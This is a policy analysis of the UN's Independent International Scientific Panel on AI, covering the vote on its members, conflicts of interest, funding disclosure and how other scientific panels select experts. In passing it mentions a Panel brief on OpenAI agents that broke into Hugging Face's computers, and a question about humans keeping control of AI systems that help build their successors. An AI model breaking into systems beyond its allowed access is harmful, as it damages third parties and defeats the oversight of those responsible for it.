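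Governments that voted for the list were also concerned about sovereignty. The Group of 77 wants any international framework to uphold national sovereignty, and in June the Arab Group asserted each state's "sovereign right" to make its own AI policy. For the United States, sovereignty meant keeping the UN out of AI. Countries that buy their AI from abroad have less control over it to protect, and many see the UN as a way to gain some. On the day of the vote, Guterres presented the Panel as a source of advice for all states, whatever their technological capacity, in the United Nations statement *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The United States has the least to gain from such advice because it has the most AI expertise.

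The warning about authoritarian influence is harder to judge. The Panel has two members from China, one from Russia and one from Iran, far too few to impose a view on the other 36. But the members work by consensus, so a few determined members might soften a passage on a subject such as state surveillance. Nobody has shown that this happened. Governments cannot edit the reports, so they could only influence them this way through the members.

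Staying out is also an odd way to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists as a key policy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the administration has tried to minimise the role of bodies like the UN rather than lead in them. That could work if other governments also lost interest in these bodies, but 117 governments had just voted for the list.

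### Did the United States object to the Panel or to its members?

The United States objected mostly to the Panel itself. Lovelace's formal objection was to "the establishment" of the Panel "as currently constituted". "As currently constituted" could refer to the Panel's members or to its design, but neither the UN nor AP reports any criticism of a particular person. The two Americans among the 40 members serve as individuals, so their government's vote did not affect their places.

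The United States had also raised this objection before the list existed. Michael Kratsios, who headed the White House science office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. On 27 October, in a statement on military AI, the United States (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". People were still applying to join the Panel at the time, so the choice of members could not have caused these objections.

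| State | Vote | Objection to the Panel itself | Objection to the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Mandate, sovereignty, authoritarian influence | How the UN chose them, but no individual |
| Paraguay | Against | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine | Abstained | None | One member, Neznamov |
| Tunisia | Abstained | Unknown | Unknown |

The Assembly had already created the Panel in August 2025, through a resolution that the official record from the UN General Assembly lists as "adopted without vote". If the list of members had failed in February, the Panel would still have existed, but with no members. Some news reports confused the two decisions. For example, according to the subheading of Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), the United States and Paraguay voted against the Panel's "establishment".

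The United States did not ask for a vote in August, which is puzzling. Its AI Action Plan, already a month old, opposed AI governance frameworks made by international bodies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). Its delegation was also willing to force votes. At the same meeting, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, according to the United Nations summary. It lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. It had argued that such texts distracted the UN from its core mission of keeping the peace, an argument that would also have applied to the Panel.

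The United States allowed the Panel to be created and objected only when it was time to appoint the members. There is no public explanation for this. Perhaps American diplomats thought the word "non-prescriptive" made the Panel harmless, or perhaps the administration's position hardened after Kratsios's speech in September.

The United States' disapproval may affect the Panel more through funding than through its vote. The country owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget, and according to Nextgov, Trump has told officials to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others. The Panel has no budget of its own. In June, Bengio asked governments to help pay for more in-person meetings, which he said would be vital to the Panel's work.

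### Paraguay and Tunisia

The UN's summary has no statement from Paraguay or Tunisia, and neither government appears to have published an explanation in Spanish or French. Paraguay may have voted as it did because its government is on good terms with the Trump administration, but this is a guess. There is even less evidence of Tunisia's reasons. Neither country has a member on the Panel, but that is also true of most states that voted in favour.

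Both votes went against the Group of 77's statement, which welcomed Guterres's recommendation and praised his efforts to represent many regions. The Group's statements are made on behalf of its members but do not bind their votes.

### What the supporters asked for

Governments that welcomed the Panel wanted different things from it. European governments mostly talked about independence. Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. It called on the members to uphold the Panel's "scientific excellence and independence", which it considered essential to the Panel's legitimacy.

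The United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures. This would let outsiders check whether the Panel had followed its own rules. By June, the co-chairs had told the Assembly in some detail about their working groups and weekly meetings. But the EU still had to ask them how the Panel settled scientific disagreements, consulted outside experts and managed conflicts of interest, which suggests that no full set of written procedures was public by then.

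Developing countries cared more about what the Panel would study and who would benefit. China's representative wanted it to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue". Iran's representative said the voice of developing countries "must be heard". Iran had wanted member states to keep firm control of the selection during the earlier negotiations, but the UN's summary of the February meeting does not mention that demand. The Group of 77's priorities included affordable financing, access to data and closer links between the Panel and existing UN programmes.

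The Panel cannot deliver some of this, because its members are 40 unpaid experts who review research and cannot transfer technology or finance data centres. They can choose their subjects, though, and one of their seven working groups covers capacity-building, according to the United Nations transcript of the June briefing.

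## How independent are the members of governments and companies?

All 40 members have promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else, and they must disclose their conflicts of interest. But the UN does not publish these disclosures, and no public rule requires a member to withdraw from a topic. Judging by their biographies, 26 members work mainly for universities and eight for companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. There is no public evidence that an employer or a government has told a member what to write.

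### What does "personal capacity" require?

According to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each member is a UN "expert on mission", someone who carries out a task for the UN without joining its staff. On taking up this legal status, each member "declared and promised" not to seek or accept instructions about Panel work from any government or other source. UN regulations on conduct and accountability also apply to them.

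The status also protects members. Countries that have joined a 1946 treaty on the UN's privileges and immunities may not prosecute experts on mission for what they say or write as part of their work. This could matter to Maria Ressa, who told the General Assembly in June that her government was "no longer trying to jail me", according to the UN transcript.

"Other source" includes employers, so Microsoft may not tell Girmaw Abebe Tadesse what to write about Microsoft. But the promise covers only instructions, and even without them a member can usually guess what an employer would like to read. Microsoft still decides on Tadesse's salary and promotion, just as a ministry may decide whether a professor's laboratory gets its next grant.

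In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly also required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep this information up to date. Candidates had to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing.

In about three months, the Panel held more than 60 online meetings and three days of talks in Madrid. Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week. The UN doesn't pay the members, so their employers in effect donated much of this time, though no list of donors includes these contributions.

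### Did the UAE join the Panel?

States cannot be members of the panel, so the Assembly appointed Tuka Alhanai, an Emirati, as an individual. The day after Guterres submitted his list, Aletihad ran the incorrect headline "UAE joins UN independent scientific panel on AI", though the article itself is accurate on this point.

At the June briefing, Poland's representative was "happy and proud" that a Polish citizen was on the Panel. Brazil's representative went further and said that Panel member Teresa Ludermir "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated for". Such praise doesn't mean that a government gives a scientist orders, but Brazil's remark would make it a little more awkward for Ludermir to disagree with the country's approach in public.

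The Panel's July report gives the members' names and countries but not their employers. Nationality helped decide who was chosen, but it does not oblige members to speak for their countries. Readers looking for conflicts of interest need to know where the members work, and they have to look that up on the Panel's website.

In July the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was about to convene another new UN body, the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the head of Amazon would also be a member. These people were presumably invited for the posts they hold. The commission would lose its link to Salesforce if Benioff left the company, whereas Silvio Savarese, its chief scientist, would stay on the Panel if he left Salesforce.

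### Who sees the disclosures, and what happens next?

The public does not see the members' declarations of interests. In July 2026 the Panel's United Nations website had pages for the report, the members, a timeline, frequently asked questions and resources, but none for these declarations.

At the June briefing, the European Union's representative asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to "major tech companies, AI labs, or national research institutes". Pakistan wanted safeguards because of large companies' role in AI research, and France called for detachment from considerations of power and money.

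Ressa answered that the Panel had built in safeguards from the start, including ongoing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who could enter meetings or see documents. She distinguished interest, which she considered healthy, from interference, which the members would raise openly among themselves. She also admitted that they had felt the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field.

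She explained how the Panel collects information and keeps outsiders away, but not who examines the disclosures or what happens when one reveals a problem. The UN's FAQ describes the duty to disclose as the main safeguard but also names no reviewer. UN officials presumably saw the disclosures that applicants made in 2025, though it is unclear whether anyone lost a place because of them.

The Assembly left these questions to the members. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, points out in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments set the conflict-of-interest policies of the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. On the AI Panel, he writes, the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to set the rules and then apply them. The Panel has no vice-chairs, which seems to leave this to the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa. Both have interests of their own, Bengio at LawZero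 and Ressa at Rappler, so somebody else would have to review their disclosures.

No published rule specifies when members should withdraw over a conflict of interest. Suppose a working group drafts a paragraph about chatbots that harm children, and the evidence includes Meta products. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, could join that group, because members chose their own groups. He could also challenge the wording later, as any member can. He might choose to stay out of it, though he might also know more about the subject than anyone else in the group. Bengio told the Assembly that no single member could veto what the majority thought. That limits the damage one member with a conflict could do, but it would not stop that member from getting a sentence softened.

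The EU also asked how the Panel kept organisations affiliated with its members out of its internal deliberations. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, is one such organisation. It has since announced that several people from its community contributed to the July report, and described its own involvement as "at various levels". This may mean only ordinary research assistance, which busy professors often need. The list of support staff at the end of the report includes three drafters from the United Nations University, who answered to the Panel on content, but nobody from Mila.

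### Who employs the members?

The table sorts the members by the main employer listed in their United Nations biographies. Where a biography lists several posts, the table usually uses the first or most senior one.

| Main employer | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 26 | Bengio, Schölkopf, Livingstone and 23 others |
| US technology company | 4 | Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
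| Company the member co-founded or runs | 3 | Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Maria Ressa (Rappler) |
| State-owned bank | 1 | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank) |
| Public research body or programme | 3 | Qinghua Lu (CSIRO), Leslie Teo (AI Singapore), Jian Wang (Zhejiang Lab) |
| Non-profit | 1 | Bilal Mateen (PATH) |
| Not named in the biography | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song |

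Oweke writes that four of the 40 hold primary positions at "U.S. big tech firms", presumably meaning the four people at American technology companies. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford, and Orús and Ressa have academic posts too, so a different way of counting would put them in a different category.

At least 12 of the 40 members work for a company or helped to found one. Eight of them work mainly for companies. Of the other four, Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before he moved to Zhejiang Lab. No biography mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

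Some members also have roles close to a government. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Lu works for the Australian government's science agency, and Teo works for Singapore's national AI programme. The UN's biographies page lists "government/international organization" among the members' backgrounds, but its FAQ omits that category from an otherwise almost identical list.

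Several of the universities are public, but a salary from a public university is a weak reason to suspect a professor of speaking for the state. It is a stronger reason in countries where the government has less respect for academic freedom. The biographies leave out shares, consulting fees and research grants, and a professor with a large grant from a company may have more to lose than one of its junior employees.

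### Should people from AI companies be on the Panel?

The main argument for including people who work for governments and companies is that they know things outsiders do not. Companies train nearly all the most advanced AI models, and they do not publish everything they learn. A panel without anyone from industry might misunderstand how developers test a model, or mistake a company's marketing for an accurate description of what its product can do.

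The IAP, a global network of scientific academies, notes in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that such a position may bring a panel insight it badly needs. A biased member may also be useful, because a panel may need one strongly held view to balance another. The IAP therefore decided against rigid standards.

Visible conflicts of interest are also easier to correct for. Everyone on the Panel knows that Barral works for Google DeepMind and can read her suggestions with that in mind. If the UN had excluded company employees, it would have kept out the people with the most obvious conflicts but still admitted consultants and grant holders, whose conflicts are less obvious.

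There are also good reasons to worry about these members' independence. Oweke writes that some of the technology companies with employees on the Panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff, and he doubts that the Panel can be kept free of these companies' influence. Employees who have seen this happen to a colleague may be careful without being told to. The IAP also warns that an allegation of a conflict of interest can undermine a report even if its panel was fully competent.

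The Panel could also get much of the companies' knowledge without giving their employees seats. The Assembly allows it to consult outside experts informally, so it could have asked a researcher at Meta to explain a training method without including her in the discussion of what to write. This is probably the best objection to the present arrangement. But consultation works less well for a body that writes quickly, because someone who takes part in every draft will catch mistakes that an occasional guest would miss.

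These ties are hard to judge from outside, as one passage in the July report shows. The summary's list of useful AI applications begins with AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold, and Barral leads AI research there. Almost any group of scientists would have chosen the same example, because AlphaFold is among the best-known successes of AI in science. The report carries a standard notice that mentioning a product does not imply UN endorsement, but it could easily have added a short note that one member works for AlphaFold's maker.

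The four are a small minority of the Panel's 40 members. The Panel benefits from having them, and would benefit just as much if they did not work on passages about their own employers.

### Ukraine's objection to Andrei Neznamov

Andrei Neznamov is the only member a government has publicly singled out. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine's representative said on the day of the vote that Neznamov had close links to several Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and that this raised serious concerns about a potential conflict of interest.

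Neznamov's official biography confirms the links, but Ukraine's representative exaggerated his position at Sberbank. He is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" there, a senior manager in one area, and does not run the bank.

He did not break any rule by applying. The Assembly's resolution barred only UN employees, and Ukraine joined the consensus on it. If working for a state disqualified a member, Lu and Teo would have to leave too, and nobody has objected to them. Much of Ukraine's concern comes from Russia's war on it. The war is a serious reason to distrust the Russian government, but the Panel's mandate excludes military AI, and distrust of a government is not evidence about what one of its citizens does on a scientific panel.

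Neznamov's case is still more difficult than most because he has several kinds of ties. He works for state-controlled Sberbank, he chairs a national commission on AI ethics, and Russia nominated him. Sberbank also develops its own language models, so he has a commercial interest as well as a political one. Ukraine's representative did not raise the commercial interest, at least in the UN's summary.

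The 386 references in the Panel's July report include a post on Sberbank's own blog about GigaChat, the bank's language model. The report cites it alongside sources on models from the Russian company Yandex and from developers in India, Japan, South Korea and the UAE. The Panel seems to have been giving examples of models from many countries, and it would have been stranger to leave GigaChat out than to include it.

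Neither Neznamov nor the Russian government seems to have answered Ukraine in public, and the UN's summary of the February meeting includes no Russian reply. Russia's representative did not mention Neznamov when he spoke at the June briefing, where his questions were much like everyone else's. He asked for a politically neutral report limited to non-military uses of AI, and he asked how humans could keep control of systems that help to build their own successors. Bengio answered him at some length.

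### Who pays for the Panel?

The July report lists four donors that added to the UN's existing resources: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder. The secretariat thanks them and writes that the Panel could not have done its job without them.

Members receive no salary from this money, which presumably pays for staff, travel and meetings. Spain had offered to host the first in-person meeting, so its contribution probably included the gathering in Madrid. Two officials at ODET, the UN technology office that coordinates the secretariat, handle fundraising and logistics. This gives members some distance from the donors, though Bengio himself asked governments for money in June.

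All three donor governments have nationals on the Panel, and Japan's government also relies on one of them, Matsuo, for advice on its AI strategy. These connections do not show that a donor asked for anything, and the Assembly had appointed all four of these members before the donors were acknowledged in the July report.

A week after the report came out, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, criticised how little the Panel had revealed about its funding. According to the article, the Panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. It also has not published any member's declaration of interests. The article states that "this is not evidence of capture".

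The General Assembly asked for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of donors' names without amounts meets that request only in the narrowest sense. Readers cannot tell whether the Omidyar Network Fund paid for a few plane tickets or half of the secretariat, and the difference matters if the Panel has to assess something a donor cares about.

Tucker and colleagues also see an irony in the funding. The Panel warns that a few rich countries and companies control AI, yet three high-income governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth" pay for its work. This is awkward but hard to avoid, because poorer governments have less to give. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody could match one government's money to one piece of work. This would be better than turning the money down.

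Their worry about governments filtering the Panel's reports is less convincing, because those reports need no approval from governments or the UN. They compare the Panel with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary line by line, and say it is unclear whether the AI Panel faces anything similar.

The Panel warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but according to the article, the Panel itself relies heavily on tests and forecasts from developers and people close to them. Changing the membership would do little about this, because even a panel of 40 professors with no company ties would depend on the companies for much of its data.

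The article ends with disclosures of Virginia Dignum's part in proposing the Panel, her research group's grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, and the magazine's own funding from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures include more about the critics' funding than the UN has published about the 40 members' funding. Nobody from the Panel appears to have replied to the article directly.

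### The Byline Times investigation

A second dispute began on 25 September 2026 in the British newspaper Byline Times. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies it had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The charge was more pointed because it came four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers.

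Showing an indirect tie between the Panel and OpenAI or Anthropic requires evidence that a person or foundation financed the company, and separate evidence that the same funder has a connection to the Panel or one of its members. Grant records and company filings can establish both. It is much harder to show that the connection changed what the Panel wrote, and a list of donors cannot show that.

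The Panel's documents name its four donors, but not who funds members' institutes, companies and charities. For example, the biographies do not show where LawZero, which Bengio runs, gets its money. So readers cannot use the Panel's publications to confirm or refute Ahmed's charge.

It is also unclear how such a tie would influence a report. A donor who owns part of an AI company might prefer a mild report, while one who gave money to OpenAI in its early years because of worries about AI safety might prefer an alarming one. The brief on the Hugging Face incident did little to help OpenAI, whichever of the Panel's two explanations is right.

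The UN's acknowledgement is less serious than it sounds. The Assembly required members to disclose conflicts of interest because it expected experts to have some, and given how much money is in the field, it would be suspicious if none of the 40 members did. It matters more whether the members had disclosed these ties before a journalist found them and what the Panel then did, but the UN's FAQ doesn't cover either point.

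Publishing the declarations in February would have made the story much smaller, because readers could have compared the newspaper's findings with what the members had declared.

### How other bodies handle conflicts of interest

International scientific committees routinely ask their experts to declare their interests, but differ in how much of those declarations they publish. The first three rows of the table follow the comparison by Tucker and colleagues.

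| Body | Rule | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert fills in a disclosure form | Individual forms, in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Experts' interests are disclosed ahead of meetings and reports | Interests connected with that piece of work |
| IPCC | Each expert makes a confidential disclosure to a standing committee | That a committee exists and reviews the forms |
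| UN scientific panel on AI | Members disclose at nomination and afterwards | Only that the duty exists |

The IPCC is the least open of the other three, but it has a committee that reviews disclosure forms, so the public knows that someone has checked them even when it cannot see them. Members of the AI Panel may be reviewing one another's disclosures, but the public has only Ressa's description to rely on.

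The European Union (2025) was stricter about its own scientific panel on AI, deciding that the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Under such a rule, the UN Panel would lose Barral, Abebe Tadesse, Nickel, Savarese and Neznamov, and probably Orús. It might also lose Teo, whose team at AI Singapore releases a language model for Southeast Asia. The EU has a good reason to be strict, because its experts help regulators enforce the law against particular companies, whereas the UN Panel cannot fine or ban anyone.

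The European Medicines Agency is not a perfect model for the AI Panel either. The agency's experts help decide whether a particular company may sell a particular drug, so one hidden payment could be worth a great deal, whereas the Panel summarises research on a whole field. Tucker and colleagues still want the Panel to follow the agency, publish itemised declarations for each member, set up a standing committee and adopt rules on when a member must step aside.

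The arguments against full publication are that the members are unpaid volunteers and that some live under governments that might use their financial details against them. Ressa has faced legal cases and organised harassment. The Panel could instead publish members' employers, company shares, consulting work and large research grants, and keep family and other private matters confidential. A rule on withdrawing from discussions would not expose anyone's finances and would probably do more good than the database.

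### Has anything changed since?

The UN still listed all 40 members on 21 September 2026, four days before the Byline Times article. No resignation, replacement or new disclosure rule seems to have been announced by early December.

The members could publish their declarations without waiting for governments to act, because the Assembly let them decide the Panel's procedures. They could do so with their next annual report, which is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments could require publication when they review the Global Digital Compact later that year, though the members they appointed in 2026 applied under rules that did not mention publication.

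## How do other scientific panels choose their members?

The international panels on climate and biodiversity rely mainly on governments to nominate candidates. The UN's recent expert bodies have started with a public call for candidates and left the choice to the Secretary-General. Of the six bodies in the table below, only the AI Panel let anyone apply and then let every UN member state vote on the names.

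These bodies are structured differently, so the table covers the people in each whose role is closest to that of the AI Panel's 40 members. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has 195 governments as members, and the scientists who write its reports are called authors. IPBES, which assesses research on biodiversity, also has governments as members and separate authors for each report, but it has a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel that oversees the science as well.

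| Body | Who may nominate | Who selects | Who confirms | How many serve | Rules on balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (authors and review editors) | Governments, observer organisations, elected officers of the IPCC | The elected officers of each working group | No vote on names, but the officers report to governments on how they chose | 664 for the current report | Range of views, region, gender, newcomers and veterans; normally two or more authors from developing countries in each team |
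| IPBES (Multidisciplinary Expert Panel) | Member governments | Each of five regions picks five people | All member governments, by consensus or by vote | 25 | Five per region; regions consider gender and discipline |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and three international organisations, for advisers only | The chair picks the writers | Nobody | Over 100 contributing experts, 32 advisers | Range of backgrounds among writers; one adviser per country or organisation |
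| High-Level Advisory Body on AI (2023–24) | Anyone, including the candidates themselves | Secretary-General | Nobody | 39 | Region, gender, age, discipline |
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war | States, academic institutions, qualified individuals | Secretary-General, with advice from UN agencies | Nobody | 21 | Region and gender |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Anyone may apply; states may also nominate | Secretary-General | General Assembly | 40 | Region and gender; at most two per nationality and two per affiliation |

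### Who can become a candidate?

An AI researcher could apply to the Panel directly, whereas a climate scientist who wants to write for the IPCC has to contact a focal point, the office that handles nominations for a government or organisation. But a government can't easily keep a scientist out, because under the IPCC (2013) procedures, observer organisations can also nominate people, and the officers who choose the authors may add experts whose publications they know.

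Governments have more control at IPBES. Only they can propose candidates for the expert panel, according to its *Note on the nomination and selection process for members* (2025). Under that rule, Maria Ressa would have needed a government to propose her, and because of her legal troubles at home, she might have needed a foreign one.

The UN had used a public call before, for the High-Level Advisory Body, the temporary group that first proposed the AI Panel. The UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page invited people to nominate themselves, and the UN chose 39 people from more than 2,000 nominations. The IPCC appointed a much larger share of its nominees in August 2025, 664 of 3,771, or more than one in six. This difference doesn't make the AI Panel's members better than the IPCC's, because governments and organisations had presumably filtered out many weaker candidates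 before the IPCC received any names, whereas the UN had to do all of its own filtering.

IPBES is far more open about its candidates. It posts the name and curriculum vitae of everyone proposed for its expert panel, along with the government that proposed them. If the UN had done the same for governments' nominees to the AI Panel, anyone could have counted how many of them got a place.

### Who makes the choice?

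At the IPCC, officers elected by governments select the authors and must then report to governments on the process and on how far they achieved the required balance. Guterres did not have to make a similar report, though one would have addressed much of the American complaint about transparency without naming any rejected applicants.

The IPCC has no limit on authors from one country. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, counted 59 authors from the United Kingdom and 55 from the United States for the current report. With 664 places, the IPCC could include that many and still have people from 111 countries, 51 per cent of them from developing countries and economies in transition. A limit of two per nationality makes more sense for a panel of 40, which has much less room. Women make up 46 per cent of the IPCC's authors, about the same share as on the AI Panel.

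IPBES gives each region the same number of seats on its expert panel. The Western group therefore has a fifth of them, compared with three eighths on the AI Panel.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives the most control to one person, its chair. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. The government wrote these rules for the first report, but the second kept the same division between writers and government advisers. Yoshua Bengio chaired both reports. He has much less power as co-chair of the UN Panel, because he did not choose his colleagues and needs their agreement on the text.

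When the Secretary-General makes the choice alone, he has a good deal of freedom. The UN planned for up to 32 experts on the Advisory Body, but it ended up with 39. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, as one of them. The Assembly fixed the AI Panel at 40 members, so Guterres could not add seats to satisfy a region or a government.

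The choice of members also matters more for the AI Panel because its 40 members run the body and write its reports. At IPBES, the 25 experts oversee the work and select each report's authors from people whom governments and observers nominate. If a report needs an economist, they can pick one. The AI Panel can consult an outside economist informally, but it cannot appoint one as a member.

### Does government nomination win trust?

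Tony Oweke writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that too much government involvement can make scientific findings less credible, while complete isolation from governments can make them irrelevant to policymakers.

Government nomination can produce agreement on a panel's members, as it did at IPBES. On 6 February 2026, two days after Guterres submitted his list for the AI Panel, IPBES's regions presented their nominees, and governments elected the new expert panel by acclamation, without a ballot. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, described the election as "smooth" in its *Daily report for 6 February 2026* (2026). The General Assembly needed a recorded vote to appoint the AI Panel six days later.

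Nominating an expert can also commit a government to making sure the expert has funding. IPBES doesn't pay for experts from developed countries to attend its meetings, so it wants their governments to propose candidates who have the money to attend. The AI Panel relies on a few donors for much of this funding, and governments have no duty to contribute when one of their citizens is a member.

But that trust was gone by the afternoon, when the same governments got stuck on how to describe harmful subsidies in the summary of a report on business and biodiversity. One observer feared the "IPCC-ification of IPBES", meaning that its talks would become as political as those on climate. The absence of the United States may also have helped the election go smoothly. It had forced the vote on the AI Panel, and had ordered its own withdrawal from IPBES a month before the IPBES election.

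The quarrel over subsidies was about the text rather than the experts. Governments approve IPCC and IPBES summaries line by line, which gives them far more opportunity to interfere than having a say in who sits on a panel. They have no such power over the AI Panel's reports, so they could have had a larger role in choosing its members without bringing in most of the other two bodies' political problems.

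But nomination has its own political risks. For the *International AI Safety Report*, each participating country names one adviser. In July 2025, judging by the posts in the UK government's list, more than half of the 28 advisers worked for a ministry or public agency, and only four had the title of professor or academic. The American adviser was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The advisers may have been very useful, since they could explain the report to their governments. But if governments had filled the AI Panel in the same way, it would have had many more officials and fewer scientists.

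Some governments did choose leading researchers. India chose Balaraman Ravindran as its adviser, and he now sits on the AI Panel as an individual. The UN nominated Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

### Does selection by scientists cost governments' support?

The *International AI Safety Report* also shows the advantages and drawbacks of letting a scientist choose the members. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 independent experts had full discretion over the content, while advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD gave "technical feedback only". Under the original rules, advisers who still disagreed with the final text could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix, but they could not block it.

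The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were avoiding international commitments. The United States lost little influence by withdrawing its support, because governments could not change the text and the experts could publish without their backing.

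More control would probably not have persuaded the United States to stay. It had far more control at the IPCC and IPBES, where it could nominate experts and negotiate every line of a summary, and it decided to leave both. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* dates the withdrawal order to 7 January 2026. A say in choosing members will not persuade a government to stay if it objects to such bodies in principle. It may do more to keep governments that are merely lukewarm, though the experience of these bodies doesn't show how much.

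Individual scientists are less affected. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, that US scientists might still contribute to the climate assessments, although their country would no longer help guide the work. The AI Panel's two American members are in a similar position.

### What did the Panel gain and lose?

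An open call gave the AI Panel independence, and its members were also approved with 117 votes. The UN's other recent expert bodies lack that form of approval. Nobody outside the UN confirmed the members of the Advisory Body or the nuclear war panel. If a government questions the AI Panel members' right to assess AI for the whole world, they can cite the vote.

The AI panel's selection took 140 days from the opening of the call to the Assembly's vote, and only eight of those days were spent waiting for the vote. The nuclear war panel took 164 days from its call for nominations to the announcement of its 21 members, even without a vote on the names.

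Governments had disagreed about whether to create that panel. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it in committee, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) by Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. But the Secretary-General appointed the members himself, under the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

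By contrast, governments created the AI Panel without a vote and then voted on its members. The vote on members gave Ukraine an occasion to object publicly to Andrei Neznamov. Governments had no similar occasion with the nuclear war panel, though some might well have objected to its scientists from Los Alamos in the United States and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, both of which work on nuclear weapons.

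Yet the vote came too late to change anything. At IPBES, the regions discuss candidates before the election and can adjust their choices to improve the balance. Under that method, Neznamov would have needed the support of the Eastern European group, to which Ukraine also belongs, and if the group had failed to agree, all the governments would have decided. This would have given Ukraine influence over the choice, but Russia could also have held up any Ukrainian candidate, and outsiders could not have followed the bargaining.

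The Panel's method also depends heavily on the Secretary-General. A careful one can use the open call to find people no government would have thought of, but a careless or partisan one could produce a poor list that still met every formal limit. Governments would then have to accept the list or leave the Panel empty. The other UN bodies that a Secretary-General has appointed share this weakness, but it will probably matter eventually for the AI Panel because the Panel is meant to be permanent.

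On balance, the combination suits a panel that has to publish every year. Regional bargaining over the members would have made the Panel slower and more political, and government approval of its text would have been worse. The UN should still be as open as the older bodies about the nominees and the reasons for the final choice.

### What could change in 2029?

All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The UN General Assembly did not say whether the same procedure should apply again, but governments can decide this when they review the Global Digital Compact. If the next selection takes as long as the first, the call must open by 25 September 2028 for new members to start on time.

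Repeating the procedure under the next Secretary-General would be simplest. But if none of the 40 members returned, the new panel would have to organise itself and write an annual report within months, as the first did, and there is no good reason to put a second group through this.

IPBES avoids the problem by letting its experts serve two consecutive three-year terms. When the last term ended in February 2026, 15 of the 25 had to leave and ten could stand again. The AI Panel could similarly keep perhaps half of its members in 2029. But members who want a second term may hesitate to annoy the Secretary-General, who draws up the list, or a government that might nominate them. Staggered terms without re-election would preserve experience and remove this reason for caution. In 2029, the Assembly could appoint 20 people for three years and 20 for five, then replace each group when its term ended.

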